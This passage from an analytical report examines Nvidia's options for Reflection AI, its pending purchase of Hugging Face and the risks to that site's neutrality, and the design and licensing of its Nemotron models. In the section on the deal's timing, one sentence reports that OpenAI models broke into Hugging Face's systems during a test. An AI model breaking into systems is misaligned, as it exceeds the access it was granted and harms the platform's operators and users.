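At Reflection's last valuation, Nvidia would have to pay the other shareholders about $25 billion. That is roughly twice the price of Hugging Face and about five weeks of Nvidia's profit at the rate of the October quarter. The full valuation of $27.5 billion comes to about $120 million per Reflection employee, which is a lot for a company with one released model and hardly any known revenue. No report has given a price, and the actual price could differ widely from this estimate.

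The investors would disagree about what price is fair. At $27.5 billion, those who bought in October 2025 would get back two and a half to three times their money. Particle.news' *Nvidia Leads $2 Billion Round for Reflection AI* lists many of them, including DST, B Capital and Eric Yuan, the founder of Zoom. Investors from the 2026 round would only break even, so they would have reason to hold out for more. Startup shares often carry a right to get the original investment back before others receive anything, which would protect the 2026 investors if the price fell.

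After the purchase, Reflection would have no outside investors and only as much independence as Nvidia allowed. Nvidia could keep it as a separate unit with its own name or merge its staff into Nvidia's existing model teams. Nvidia would control everything described above, including the larger model and the licences. It would also take over Reflection's contracts, including the one to pay $150 million a month for SpaceX's data centre, where Nvidia would be renting back chips it had made and sold.

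### Hiring the staff and licensing the technology

In an acqui-hire, Nvidia would get staff and a licence but no control of the company, and Reflection would keep its contracts. The licence would be odd because Nvidia doesn't need permission to use Beam. Nvidia would be paying for the larger model, data and training methods that Reflection has not published, and above all for the investors' consent to the loss of the team. Such deals can be expensive, and Nvidia's deal with the chip startup Groq reportedly cost $20 billion. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Reportedly Plans $7 Billion Poolside Deal* describes a similar plan for Poolside, another model developer. Nvidia would pay about $6 billion for a licence and most of the engineers, and invest a further $1 billion at a valuation of $12 billion. The plan is unconfirmed, and the article relies on a single unnamed report. If the report is accurate,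 the plan shows how Nvidia can combine an acqui-hire with a larger stake.

The other investors would still hold their shares, but the company would have lost most of its engineers. They would depend on Reflection to pay out the fee through a dividend or share buyback. As a shareholder, Nvidia would get back 7% to 9% of any payout.

Reflection would remain formally independent, but it is unclear what it would do. Riley notes that Groq could carry on with its cloud business after its founder left. But Reflection's hosted service runs a model that any other company can also host. Reflection could keep customising Beam for customers, but it would probably have to stop training new models, and it would no longer need most of the compute it rents. This option would get Nvidia nearly everything it could want from a purchase except the brand and the customers, and it might damage Reflection more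 than a purchase would.

### Buying more shares

Nvidia could buy newly issued shares, which would give Reflection the money, or existing shares, which would pay only the investors selling them. The reports do not distinguish between the two, but new shares seem more likely because Reflection badly needs money for compute.

Each dollar would buy a much smaller stake than in 2025. Another $800 million at a valuation of $27.5 billion would raise Nvidia's stake by only about 2.5 percentage points. To reach 20% through new shares, Nvidia would need to invest roughly $3.8 billion if it now owns 9.1%, or $4.4 billion if it owns 7.3%. Reflection could cover its contracts with SpaceX and Nebius for almost 22 months with $3.8 billion. Buying a majority through new shares would take more than $22 billion, nearly as much as buying out all the other shareholders, but the cash would stay inside a company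 that Nvidia controlled.

Even a 20% stake would not give Nvidia control of Reflection, but Nvidia might ask for a board seat and a veto over a sale to another buyer. The other investors would have to decide whether the cash was worth those terms. Their percentage stakes would shrink by about an eighth, which they might gladly accept because the alternative could be a funding round at a lower valuation. A large Nvidia stake could also deter other potential buyers, such as a cloud company that makes its own chips, leaving Nvidia as the only realistic buyer later.

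### Supplying more computing power

This option appears in both reports and would change Reflection's formal ownership the least. Nvidia could give Reflection priority for new chips, rent capacity from a cloud company and pass it on, or guarantee Reflection's rent, as it has agreed to do for OpenAI in Ohio. Unless Reflection paid in shares instead of cash, Nvidia would gain no shares or votes, and the other investors would keep their percentages.

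Such help would be useful to Reflection because its SpaceX contract has a 90-day exit clause. The Next Web (2026) reported in June that the clause applies after the first three months, so SpaceX was already free to give notice by the time the talks became public. A long-term supply agreement with Nvidia would leave Reflection less exposed if SpaceX did so. The agreement could also provide chips for the data centre Reflection plans to build in South Korea.

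The drawback for Reflection would be greater dependence on Nvidia, which already makes the chips Reflection rents. If Nvidia also provided the compute directly, Reflection would find it harder to try other companies' processors or to refuse Nvidia's terms in the next funding round.

Nvidia has previously combined an investment in an AI developer with an agreement to supply it with chips. In March 2026 it made a new investment in Thinking Machines Lab, the US developer of Inkling, and agreed to supply it with at least one gigawatt of its upcoming Vera Rubin systems over several years, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia to Invest in Thinking Machines Lab and Supply AI Chips* (2026). The companies announced the deal but did not publish its financial terms. It is the closest match to what Bloomberg's source described for Reflection. A similar deal would change Reflection's existing relationship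 with Nvidia less than any other possible outcome.

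## What does Nvidia gain by buying Hugging Face?

Buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia the website and much of the software that developers use to find, download and run open-weight models, though it would add almost nothing to Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open to its competitors, but it could still do much to favour its own products without breaking its promises.

### How a model passes through Hugging Face

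Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is a useful model to follow because it comes from a Chinese developer and runs on Chinese chips. To publish it, Z.ai creates a repository, a folder on Hugging Face's servers that records every change, and uploads the weights. The model's 744 billion weights take up about 744 gigabytes even at one byte each. Z.ai also adds a small configuration file that describes the model's structure, such as its number of layers.

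The front page of the repository is the model card, where the developer explains how to use the model. *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face*, a blog post by the Italian IT company noze, describes the card for GLM-5.3. The card includes recommended settings, notes on Z.ai's tests, links to instructions for running the model on a server, and a method for running it on Ascend, Huawei's line of AI chips. Someone who copies only the weight files gets the model without these instructions, which noze considers the part that often takes longest to work out.

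Developers usually get a model by writing a line of code with its name, and a free software library from Hugging Face fetches the files. The library connects to huggingface.co by default. Users can send all downloads to a different server, such as a mirror (a copy of the files that someone else keeps), by changing a single setting, HF_ENDPOINT, but few do so until they need to.

The program then has to turn the files into a working model. A popular tool for this is Transformers, another free library that Hugging Face maintains. It reads the configuration file, picks the code that matches the model's design and loads the weights. A model with a new design needs new code, and many users cannot easily run the model until somebody writes that code and Hugging Face's engineers accept it into the library. Other people upload their own versions of a popular model, such as compressed ones for smaller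 machines, to separate repositories.

Hugging Face doesn't charge for storing or downloading public models. It earns money from companies that want private storage, control over which employees can see which models, or hosting. A hosting customer picks a model, a cloud company and a type of processor, and Hugging Face sets up the server and charges for the time it runs. It also passes requests on to outside hosting companies, which have included the AI chipmakers Cerebras and SambaNova.

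### Size, revenue and investors

More than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use Hugging Face, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), the blog post that announced the deal. They share more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications. Estrada (2026) reports in *Nvidia’s $13 billion Hugging Face bet reveals Jensen Huang’s vision* that the company's revenue is about $150 million a year and that it has described itself as close to profitable. Most of the 200,000 companies probably pay nothing, and even if all the revenue came from them, they would pay an average of only $750 a year each.

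Three French entrepreneurs, Clément Delangue, Julien Chaumond and Thomas Wolf, founded Hugging Face in New York in 2016. It has since raised $395 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*). Salesforce's investment arm led Hugging Face's last funding round, in 2023, which raised $235 million and valued the company at $4.5 billion. Nvidia took part, as did three of its competitors, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, which will now receive some of Nvidia's money, as SiliconANGLE points out. With four rival chipmakers among its shareholders, Hugging Face had good reason to treat them all alike.

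### The agreement of September 2026

The exact price is $12,930,300,000. Nvidia will pay Hugging Face's shareholders about $11.9 billion of this and has set aside up to $1 billion in shares for employees who join Nvidia and stay, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B*, which cites Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator. The price is often given as 86 times annual revenue, but without the employees' shares it is about 79 times revenue and 2.6 times Hugging Face's 2023 valuation. The deal is Nvidia's largest purchase of a whole company, at nearly twice the $6.9 billion it agreed to pay for the network equipment maker Mellanox in 2019, although its deal with Groq cost more.

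Huang and Delangue both say that Delangue approached Huang first. Huang wrote that "Clem came to me" while thinking about the company's future, and Delangue told CNBC that this happened over the summer, according to Euronews (2026). Delangue told reporters that Hugging Face had turned down many earlier offers, but that this summer "the planets aligned". He wants the site to reach 100 million users in the next few years and thinks Nvidia's support will get it there faster.

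This was a change of mind for Hugging Face, which in 2025 reportedly refused a $500 million investment from Nvidia at a valuation of $7 billion. The money would have bought roughly 7% of the company. The founders wanted to protect the site's independence, and the deal would have made Nvidia the largest minority shareholder, according to the Financial Times, cited in Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji*. Delangue did not confirm the offer and said that press reports on the company's fundraising can be "quite far from reality".

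Other buyers may have influenced the timing. Business Insider reported in late August that Hugging Face was attracting takeover interest, and Salesforce reportedly tried to buy it. Delangue may have approached Huang partly to get a better offer, though nobody involved has said so. Melissa Otto, an analyst at S&P Global, suggested a simpler reason to Axios, which was that Hugging Face probably needed a richer owner to grow. Its costs may also have been rising, since OpenAI models had broken into its systems during a test that summer, and a site that so many companies rely on has to spend heavily on security.

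Nvidia does not own Hugging Face yet and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. That was still the plan on 28 October, when the US Justice Department was asking questions about the deal, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Until the purchase closes, US law requires the two companies to operate separately, so nothing Hugging Face does now is good evidence of how Nvidia would run it.

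### Why pay so much for so little revenue?

At the rate of its October quarter, Nvidia takes in $150 million about every three hours. In its note *Nvidia*, the investment research firm Morningstar calls the purchase financially "immaterial" but expects it to strengthen Nvidia's position among open-source developers. The analyst Dan Ives told Estrada that the price reflects scarcity. No other site has a comparable collection of models and users, and a competitor could not build one quickly.

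Nvidia sells most of its chips to companies, and many of the people who write AI software never buy anything from it directly. Futurum's *NVIDIA Nears $12.9B Deal for Hugging Face, Escalating AI Ecosystem Strategy* argued just before the announcement that Hugging Face would connect Nvidia with these developers. Nvidia could learn what they need and offer them its tools when they choose a model. It would also profit if a better-funded site led more people to run open-weight models.

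Buying Hugging Face also keeps it out of a competitor's hands. Amazon owns shares in Hugging Face and makes custom chips that compete with Nvidia's. If Amazon or another cloud company with its own chips had bought the site, it could have steered developers away from Nvidia. Nvidia would benefit from removing that risk even if it never used the site to steer anyone.

Fortune (2026) mentions a more practical use: Nvidia might rent out spare cloud capacity through Hugging Face. Nvidia has guaranteed some of its customers' computing deals, so it could end up with capacity that nobody else wants. At its present size, Hugging Face would not help much, because Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI's data centres in Ohio alone could reach about 700 times what the site earns in a year.

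### What has Nvidia promised?

Huang's blog post contains these commitments:

- The site will stay "an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem".
- Users will be free to pick their own models, software frameworks, clouds, hosting companies and computing platforms.
- Nobody will have to use Nvidia's hardware, because "NVIDIA compute will not be required to build on or deploy through" the site.
- Open-source and open-weight models will remain welcome "from every model builder".
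- Developers will still be able to work with several clouds and several makes of chip, which Huang calls "multi-cloud and multi-accelerator development". An accelerator is an AI chip of any make, so this covers AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's.

Huang also wrote that the team would keep its brand.

Little makes these promises binding. They appeared in a blog post, with no end date, no penalty and no outside body to check them. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* describes openness as part of "the terms of the deal", but it is a short summary of Nvidia's filing and quotes no contract clause. Even a clause in the purchase contract might not help developers much. The contract is between Nvidia and the sellers, so developers would have no obvious right to enforce it. Once the deal closes, Nvidia will own Hugging Face, and the sellers, having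 been paid, may have little reason to enforce the clause themselves.

A company that knowingly misleads its customers or investors can face legal claims. But Nvidia could argue that it meant its 2026 promises when it made them and that circumstances later changed. The promises would be much stronger if a competition authority made them a condition of approving the purchase, because breaking them would then have legal consequences.

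Open licences let anyone copy Hugging Face's Transformers and download libraries and develop their own versions, so Nvidia could not take the existing code away. But the website's code, search system and user accounts belong to Hugging Face, and no licence obliges the company's owner to run the site fairly.

Nvidia has made this kind of promise before. In 2025 it bought SchedMD, whose open-source software divides up work on many of the world's supercomputers. AI specialists worried about access to the software, and Nvidia promised to keep it open, according to 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, a Chinese article based on Reuters' reporting. How Nvidia treats SchedMD's users over the next few years will be some guide to what Hugging Face's users can expect.

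Huang resigned ten weeks after he made the promises. They remain official statements by Nvidia, but he had vouched for them personally, and the next chief executive may feel less committed to them.

### How could Nvidia favour itself without breaking its promises?

Nvidia could keep every promise on the list and still give its own products an advantage, most simply through search. The site has 3 million models and users see only a tiny fraction of them, so a high place in the search results or on the list of trending models is valuable. Nvidia has more than 500 models there, and Forlini notes that it could promote them once it owns the site. Huang promised to support other developers' models, but he did not promise to rank them fairly. Outsiders would have a reasonable chance of noticing, though, because Hugging Face publishes how often users download each model, and an Nvidia model that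 regularly appeared above more popular ones would look suspicious.

Nvidia could favor its own chips less conspicuously through default settings. The hosting page could suggest an Nvidia GPU first, or the sample code on each model's page could assume that the reader has one. Customers could still choose another chip, but many people accept whatever a page suggests. Some of these defaults would be reasonable even under a neutral owner, since most users run their models on Nvidia's hardware. That makes it hard to tell helpful defaults from biased ones.

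The speed of support for other companies' chips probably matters more. Suppose a developer releases a model with a new design, and the code to run it efficiently is ready that day for Nvidia's GPUs but three weeks later for AMD's. Hugging Face would still support AMD, as promised, but many companies test a new model in its first days and would do so on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia could create this gap by assigning more engineers to its own hardware, without slowing anyone else's work.

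Eric Hartford, who created an open-weight model called Dolphin, made this argument to Forlini. He calls Transformers "the gatekeeper for model releases" and thinks Hugging Face has so far favoured Nvidia only because Nvidia's chips are popular. He expects the library's engineers to be "unnaturally incentivized to favor Nvidia" if Nvidia owns the company, even without any conspiracy. AMD can reduce the problem by writing the code itself, since the library is open source. But Hugging Face's engineers decide when to accept outside contributions, and it is very hard to tell whether they are delaying a review deliberately or are just busy.

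Nvidia could also favour particular hosting companies. When a user asks Hugging Face to run a model without naming a host, the site has to choose one, and it could pick the cheapest, the fastest, or one that rents its chips from Nvidia. Cerebras and SambaNova could lose customers this way while remaining on the list of available hosts. A published rule for choosing the host would let outsiders check for this, but Huang did not promise one.

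noze suggests three technical checks on Nvidia's promises. Users should still be able to redirect downloads to a mirror, the site should keep working with existing software, and model cards should still accept instructions for any maker's chips. These are good tests because anyone can run them, and they would quickly expose an attempt to lock users in. They would not detect a biased ranking or slow support for AMD.

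### What could Nvidia learn from the site?

Naveen Chhabra, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Axios that Nvidia would see which models are trending, which datasets customers download and which model designs are catching on "weeks before they hit mainstream tech news". Designing a chip takes years, but Nvidia can adapt its software in weeks, so early notice could let it prepare for a new type of model while competitors were still finding out about it. Nvidia could also use the information to choose which startups to invest in.

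Rivals such as AMD already have part of this advantage, because download counts and the list of trending models are public. Nvidia would gain access to data that isn't public, such as which companies download a model, how much they use it and which processors hosting customers choose. It might also see models before their release, since developers sometimes upload them privately or send code to Transformers early. Nvidia already works with many developers before they release a model, so it may learn less this way than Chhabra suggests. Developers that build models for a rival's chips have more to worry about, because they would be storing unreleased work on Nvidia's site.

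Gartner's *First Take* (2026) advises companies that build AI products to expect their "pull data", the record of what they download, to become Nvidia's asset. Huang's promises do not cover this data. Privacy laws and Hugging Face's contracts limit how the company can use it, and Nvidia could go further by promising to keep customer records from its chip and investment teams. Nvidia would give up little by making that promise if it does not plan to use the data.

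### Would developers leave a biased site?

The usual reply to these worries is that Nvidia would make Hugging Face less valuable if it favored its own chips there. Michael Monaghan, a partner at the investment firm Founder ETFs, told Axios that keeping the site neutral between chips "retains the developers". Stanciuc also considers neutrality a big reason people use Hugging Face. If developers stopped trusting the site, they could put their models elsewhere, and Nvidia would have paid almost $13 billion for a website that earns $150 million a year.

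This is a strong reason to expect no crude favouritism, such as a ban on models built for AMD's chips, but a less convincing reason to rule out small advantages. A developer who moves to another site loses the audience of 18 million, and a user who moves loses the model cards, the compressed versions and the convenience of software already set up to use Hugging Face. Most people would put up with AMD support arriving a few weeks late rather than lose these things. Nvidia's chip business is also so much larger than Hugging Face that even a slight shift in chip sales would be worth more than the site's entire revenue. One-tenth of one percent of Nvidia's revenue in the October quarter was about $116 million, roughly three times what Hugging Face earns in a quarter.

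### Reactions and alternatives

Hartford's objections are partly about money. He told Forlini that Hugging Face never found a way for developers to earn anything from their models. "If I got a dollar for every download of Dolphin I'd be rich," he said. He is only one developer, but his complaint is easy to understand, since other people's free uploads are a large part of what Nvidia is buying.

Analysts disagreed about whether the deal was good for open-source AI, according to Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal*. Several welcomed the extra resources while noting that Nvidia would control an important distribution channel. David Linthicum, who runs his own research firm, feared that the two companies' cultures were too different. Jason Andersen of Moor Insights and Strategy asked how Nvidia would make a business out of other people's models and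 data.

AMD, Intel and Qualcomm stand to make a good profit on their 2023 investments in Hugging Face, but they will depend on a competitor's website to reach developers and will no longer own any part of it. They could respond by paying more engineers to work on open-source libraries, or by supporting another site.

The US government could restrict Chinese developers' models on Hugging Face whoever owned it, because Hugging Face is already a US company. Nvidia warned investors in its filing that such restrictions could seriously harm Hugging Face's business, according to Fox Business. Nvidia therefore has good reason to keep models from DeepSeek and Moonshot on the site, since they are among the best available there. Nvidia has also promised to leave alone material such as the instructions for Huawei's Ascend chips on GLM-5.3's model card, but it would have a commercial reason to make them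 less prominent because those chips compete directly with its own.

Chinese developers can also use ModelScope, a similar site run by Alibaba, and many publish their models both there and on Hugging Face. People in mainland China have had trouble reaching Hugging Face directly since 2023, so volunteers there set up mirrors long before Nvidia's purchase. Their experience shows that a country's developers can manage without direct access to the site, although the mirrors still copy their files from it.

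Some users are preparing to depend less on Hugging Face. On the day of the announcement, the company noze wrote that the systems it delivers to customers would include, as standard, an internal mirror and a record of which version of each model they use. It advises other companies to keep local copies of the models they need and to verify that the files have not changed. This is sensible advice whoever owns the site, and companies that follow it would still get new models from Hugging Face. The number of registered users is therefore a poor measure of trust, because a company can keep its account while moving all its everyday downloads to its own server.

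## What models does Nvidia build itself?

Nvidia's main language models are the Nemotron family, open-weight models intended mostly for agents. The company also publishes models for robots, self-driving cars, biology and quantum computers, but Nemotron is the part that overlaps with Reflection's work. Nvidia started working on language models in 2021. In June 2024 it released a large Nemotron model of its own design, but many later versions were modified copies of Meta's Llama. Nvidia stopped basing its main text models on Llama in August 2025, according to *LLM Info*, its fact sheet about the family.

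| Model | Released | Total / active weights, billions | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | 32 / 3 | Narrow tasks such as summaries and debugging |
| Nemotron 3 Super | March 2026 | 120 / 12 | Agents that work together and use tools |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 550 / 55 | Planning and difficult reasoning |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | August 2026 | 32 / 3 | Fast, cheap routine steps |
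| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | October 2026 | 120 / 12 | Text, images, documents and video |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | October 2026 | 74 / 9 | Text and images |

Nvidia expects customers to combine these models. An agent may call a model thousands of times in one job, and most of those calls are simple, so a large model can plan the work and a small one can handle the routine steps.

### How the design lowers running costs

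Most language models rely heavily on attention layers. To process a new token, an attention layer compares it with every earlier token, and the machine keeps a record of each earlier token in memory for this purpose. Each new token therefore takes more computation as the text gets longer. If an agent has already read half a million tokens, the machine has to go through half a million records in each attention layer to produce the next token.

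Nemotron 3 models replace most attention layers with Mamba-2 layers. A Mamba-2 layer keeps a single summary of the text so far and updates it with each token. The summary never grows, so the layer does no more computation for the millionth token than for the hundredth, but a summary of fixed size loses details, such as a phone number from a hundred pages earlier. The remaining attention layers are there to find such details.

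Groups of experts sit between these layers and work as they do in Beam. Nano uses six of 128 experts for each token, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), and Ultra uses 22 of 512. Ultra can use so many because of a technique called LatentMoE, which shrinks the list of numbers representing each token from 8,192 to 2,048 before the token reaches the experts. Each expert then needs about a quarter of the weights, and the GPUs send one another a quarter as much data. Nvidia uses the savings to include about four times as many experts while keeping the resources needed to run the model roughly the same.

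Nvidia's engineers tested this by training two models, each with about 73 billion weights, on the same amount of text. The LatentMoE version scored 52.9% on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, and the ordinary version scored 48.3%, according to the white paper *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025). The LatentMoE version also scored higher in the other four comparisons, by smaller margins.

Nvidia's technical report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) claims that the design as a whole makes the model much faster. With a short input and a long output, Ultra produced 5.9 times as much text per GPU as GLM-5.1 and 4.8 times as much as Kimi K2.6, but only 1.6 times as much as Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. The engineers ran all the models on Nvidia's GB200 chips, but they ran Ultra with Nvidia's own software and its competitors with vLLM, a free program that works with many makes of chip. This favoured Ultra somewhat, so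 some of the difference may come from the software.

### How good are the models?

The testing firm Artificial Analysis worked with Nvidia to test Ultra before its release in June, according to the firm's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra released* (2026). Ultra scored 47.7 on the firm's Intelligence Index, the best result for a US open-weight model at the time, and produced more than 400 tokens per second. Kimi K2.6 scored 53.9, and the best closed model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 61, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra becomes the smartest open US model*. Google's Gemma 4, which has only 31 billion weights, beat Ultra by about a point on coding.

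These scores are not comparable with those from late 2026, because Artificial Analysis revised its index in October. Ultra's 47.7, for example, is higher than the 46 that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a much newer and stronger model, scored on the revised index. The table in Reflection's technical report is a better guide to how Ultra compared with other models in the autumn, although Reflection is a competitor. Ultra has the lowest score in the table on each of the three tests that include it.

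Super VL, released on 15 October, is Nvidia's newest large model. Nvidia promotes it mainly for its speed, which exceeded 600 tokens per second on agent tasks from the Artificial Analysis index when the cloud company Baseten hosted it. Nvidia also claims that the model produces up to five times the output of other open models of similar size on a single GPU. The company has since announced Nemotron 3.5 Decision, a model with 8 billion weights that makes quick choices, such as which tool an agent should use. It planned to release that model in mid-December.

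### What does Nvidia release besides the weights?

Nvidia published Ultra's weights from before and after the later rounds of training, a compressed version, the training recipes and a large amount of data. It also released the practice tasks for reinforcement learning and a model that graded answers during training.

Even so, Nemotron is not fully open-source in the way that OLMo is. Nvidia promised to release only the data it has the right to redistribute, so outsiders cannot repeat the training exactly. Under the terms described in its fact sheet, developers may use the main text collections from the first phase of training only to train their own models and may not pass them on. Nvidia can end the agreement with 30 days' notice, and developers then have 14 days to delete their copies. Most of the data for the later phases carries a licence that allows reuse and sharing.

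Ultra and the Nemotron 3.5 models carry OpenMDW-1.1, a Linux Foundation licence that permits commercial use and doesn't restrict what people do with the models' output. Nano and the first Super carry an older licence that Nvidia wrote, which also permits commercial use. The weights are free, even for commercial products, but companies need a subscription to use Nvidia's ready-made software package for running them, at a list price of $4,500 per GPU per year.

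### Where does the $26 billion figure come from?

In March 2026, news sites reported that Nvidia would spend $26 billion on open models over five years. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* attributes the number to a filing with the US securities regulator and says Nvidia executives confirmed the plans to WIRED.

The filing is much less specific. It lists $26 billion in multi-year cloud computing contracts, according to *Nvidia Commits $26 Billion in Cloud Compute to Build Open-Weight AI Models*. The contracts run through fiscal year 2031, which ends in January 2031, with about $6 billion due in each of fiscal 2027 and 2028. Their stated purpose is "research and development efforts and DGX Cloud offerings". DGX Cloud is Nvidia's service for renting out compute, so customers may use some of this capacity. Nvidia's chip designers and robotics researchers may also use some.

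The total had been $12.6 billion three months earlier. longform.social, commenting on a later filing, gives $27.0 billion. Nvidia has committed to renting a lot of compute, and the executives' remarks suggest that open models will get a good share of it, but no published figure shows how much.

The models released so far would account for only a small part of the $26 billion. The computation in the first phase of training depends mainly on the number of active weights times the number of tokens. Ultra has 55 billion active weights and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, so it needed about twice as much computation as Beam. Reflection used 3.2 million GPU-hours for that phase, so Nvidia would need roughly 6.3 million on the same hardware. Even at $10 per GPU-hour, a deliberately high guess, that is $63 million, or about 0.24% of $26 billion. Reinforcement learning, failed experiments and the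 other models would add a lot to this. Still, either Nvidia plans to train far larger models or much of the money is for something else.

### The Nemotron Coalition

On 16 March 2026, Nvidia announced the Nemotron Coalition, a group of companies that would help it develop open models. The eight founding members were:

- Mistral, Reflection and Thinking Machines Lab, which develop large language models
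- Sarvam, which develops models for Indian languages
- Black Forest Labs, which develops image models
- Cursor, which makes a coding tool
- LangChain, which makes software for building agents
- Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine

Nvidia's website later also showed the logos of H Company, Naver, Nous and Prime Intellect.

Mistral has the most clearly defined job. It agreed to build a base model with Nvidia, which is a model that has completed only the first phase of training. Kari Briski, Nvidia's vice president for generative AI, explained at the launch in *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary* that the other members would contribute data, tests and specialist knowledge for the later phases. Reflection and Thinking Machines therefore have a supporting role, although both can train large models themselves. That role is loosely defined, since Nvidia wrote only that members "may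 contribute" and listed "expected contributions" for each.

The base model is meant to be the foundation for Nemotron 4. In August, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that the largest Nemotron 4 model would have at least a trillion weights and might be ready by late autumn (BNN Bloomberg, *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models*, 2026). Nvidia did not confirm these details. On 1 December, Nvidia announced that the first model in the new family would be Nemotron 4 Super, due in early 2027. Ultra and Lightning versions will follow.

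Almost nine months after the launch, the coalition's main project has therefore not yet produced a finished model that the public can use. The coalition's members may have helped with earlier models. *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026) credits the coalition with contributing data, research and expertise to Nemotron models in general, and names Black Forest Labs, H Company and Mistral as its European partners.

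*英伟达发布 Nemotron 4 Super 开源模型* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on the December announcement, lists Mistral, Perplexity, Databricks and three security companies as partners in Nemotron 4. It does not list Reflection or Thinking Machines. The list may be incomplete, but nothing in it suggests that Reflection has become important to the project. Reflection spent most of the year finishing Beam, so it may have had little time for anyone else's model.

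### How a model can suit one maker's chips

NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit number format, shows how a developer can fit a model to particular hardware. Developers usually train models in BF16, which stores each weight in 16 bits. Four bits can distinguish only 16 patterns, so NVFP4 limits each weight to 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives.

Most weights are much smaller than these values, so the format also stores a scale for every block of 16 weights. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.12. With a scale of 0.02, it is stored as 6, because 6 × 0.02 = 0.12. Another weight in the block, 0.055, would be 2.75 on this scale. The nearest permitted value is 3, so the weight is rounded to 0.06. Small blocks reduce these errors because an unusually large weight affects the scale of only 15 others.

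Each scale takes 8 bits, which adds half a bit per weight, so NVFP4 needs about 4.5 bits per weight. A model of Beam's size, with 501.3 billion weights, would take up about 282 gigabytes (about 250 of them for the 4-bit values), compared with 1,003 gigabytes in BF16. Actual NVFP4 files are somewhat larger because developers keep the most sensitive layers in a more precise format.

The smaller size makes the model faster on almost any chip. When a model answers only a few users at once, the processor spends most of its time fetching weights from memory, and it fetches 282 gigabytes much faster than 1,003.

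The second benefit depends on the hardware. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB200 and GB300, have circuits that multiply NVFP4 numbers directly. A GB300's peak speed is three times as high with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers. Chips without such circuits, such as Nvidia's older Hopper and Ampere, can run NVFP4 files by first converting the weights to a wider format. They still save memory, but their arithmetic is no faster and the conversion takes a little time. AMD's recent chips also have 4-bit circuits, but for a different format with larger blocks, so using them would require converting the weights and checking that the model still works well.

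Compressing a finished model can make it less accurate because its weights are rounded. Nvidia did most of the first phase of Ultra's training in NVFP4, so the weights adjusted to the rounding as the model learned. Artificial Analysis found almost no loss, scoring the NVFP4 version at 47.7 and the BF16 version at 48.2. Because Nvidia has matched the format, the chip and the model to one another, other chipmakers would have to do extra work to get the same speed from Nemotron.

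This gives Nvidia an advantage, but it doesn't tie users to Nvidia's chips, because NVFP4 weights are usually one of several versions. Nvidia also publishes Ultra in BF16, which anyone can convert for other chips. The company Unsloth offers Bolt in a format for llama.cpp, a free program that runs on many kinds of computer (Unsloth AI's *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B-A9B-GGUF*).

Cloud companies also choose different versions. Two days after Super VL came out, CoreWeave served it in NVFP4 and Crusoe in BF16, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super VL API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Crusoe charged 40 cents per million output tokens and CoreWeave 50, though Crusoe accepted much shorter texts. Customers were therefore not paying extra to avoid Nvidia's NVFP4 format, although prices in a model's first week may be promotional.

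### Does Nvidia build models only to learn?

In October 2025, Briski told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Why Nvidia Is Building Its Own LLMs*, that Nvidia has to train and run large models itself to know what its GPUs, storage and networks must be able to do. She said Nvidia did not mean Nemotron to compete with the big AI labs, which are among its most important customers. She described Nvidia's own self-driving car in similar terms: "It's not to compete," she said. "It's really just to understand." She also said Nvidia was not trying to build artificial general intelligence, since enough other developers were.

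Nvidia learns useful things from building Nemotron. When its engineers tried NVFP4 on Nano, they found that rounding turned as many as 40% of the numbers in one type of layer into zeros, so they kept those layers in an 8-bit format. A chip designer needs to know about such problems, and customers may not report them.

But Nvidia could learn all this without publishing the models, promising regular new versions or helping dozens of companies adapt them. By December 2025, Briski was also giving a commercial reason. She told reporters that if Nvidia offered the best platform for developers, people would "choose our platform, choose our GPU", according to Gizmodo's *Nvidia Wants To Be Your Open Source Model Provider*. Nvidia's executives still said that they were not trying to compete with proprietary models, but they wanted a bigger role in open ones. In August 2026, Briski described a much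 larger ambition than learning how to design chips when she told Reuters that "every company and every country needs accessible frontier open models".

The spending also suggests that Nemotron is more than a learning exercise, though less clearly. The cloud commitment peaks at $6 billion a year, about a third of Nvidia's total research and development spending in the fiscal year to January 2026. That would be a lot to spend on learning, but nobody outside Nvidia knows how much of it pays for Nemotron. The plans for Nemotron 4 are better evidence. According to The Information's sources, Nvidia wants it to challenge the best open models, which means competing with Reflection, Mistral and the Chinese developers. Learning may well have been the main purpose when the project was small, but it no longer explains the whole effort.

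### What would Reflection add?

If Nvidia bought Reflection, much of Reflection's work would duplicate its own. Both companies have trained mixture-of-experts models with 500 to 550 billion weights, built them mainly for coding and other agent work, and released them for free in NVFP4. Both are working on larger models for 2027. Nvidia would probably have to merge the two model teams or give them different jobs.

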